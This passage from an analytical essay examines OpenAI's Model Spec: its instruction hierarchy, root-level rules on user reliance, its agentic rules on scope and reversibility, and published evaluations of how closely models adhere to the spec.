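OpenAI puts more weight on explicit authority. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions in five levels: *root* rules that nobody can override in a conversation, then system, developer and user instructions, and finally *guidelines*, which a user can override even implicitly. OpenAI aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible, and puts as many rules as possible at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

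OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one its models should pursue independently. If models decided which instructions to obey by the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everybody. This is a reasonable defence of obedience in general, but someone still had to decide which rules belong at the root level.

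The ranking of instructions can decide whether Mara's player stays locked. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one replaces the earlier, so on a plain reading her midnight request overrides her noon instruction. But if she were using a bedtime app whose developer had told the model to keep the player locked until morning, the lock would hold, because a developer's instruction outranks a user's. The effect of her request would depend on who had set the lock, and in neither case would it matter how clearly she was thinking at noon.

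The rules on reliance are stricter. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 update added a root-level section on respecting real-world ties. The section discourages anything that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if she sees the assistant as a kind of companion. Neither users nor developers can override root rules, so an adult who says she would rather depend on the assistant can't turn this one off. The rule limits the assistant's behavior rather than hers, but it still puts a view of her interests ahead of her request.

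OpenAI has committed to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To do this, it has to distinguish beneficial time from non-beneficial time, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that session length can't be used to tell them apart.

In September 2025, OpenAI added two rules for models that act on a user's behalf. The assistant should stay within the scope of action the user has agreed to, and it should disclose and minimise irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. For example, holding an email in the outbox until morning would satisfy the second rule better than sending it immediately. The most recent update, from August 2026, mainly concerned teenagers, false premises in users' questions and honesty about what a model can do. OpenAI's summary of that update lists no change to the rules on autonomy or reliance.

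### Whether the models follow the rules

Both companies say that their models don't always behave as intended. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published OpenAI's own test, which has 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passes if its median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Some of the difference may be because the rules changed after OpenAI trained the older models.

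Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use. The test has fewer than three conversations per point, covers only simple everyday situations, and leaves out cases in which a model acts through other software. One of OpenAI's own models does the grading, though people checked the marking guides against answers they had labelled themselves.

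*SpecEval* (2025) also tests how closely models follow their developers' published rules, but it appeared in September, before Anthropic announced its current constitution. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals.

Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers who publish such rules should also report how they make models follow them and how well the models do so. A single pass rate would not be enough for reliance and autonomy. OpenAI's results include no separate score for either. A short conversation could show whether a model discourages a user from seeing her friends, but not whether she sees less of them after six months. To find that out, a developer would have to follow users over time and compare them with people who used a different assistant or none.
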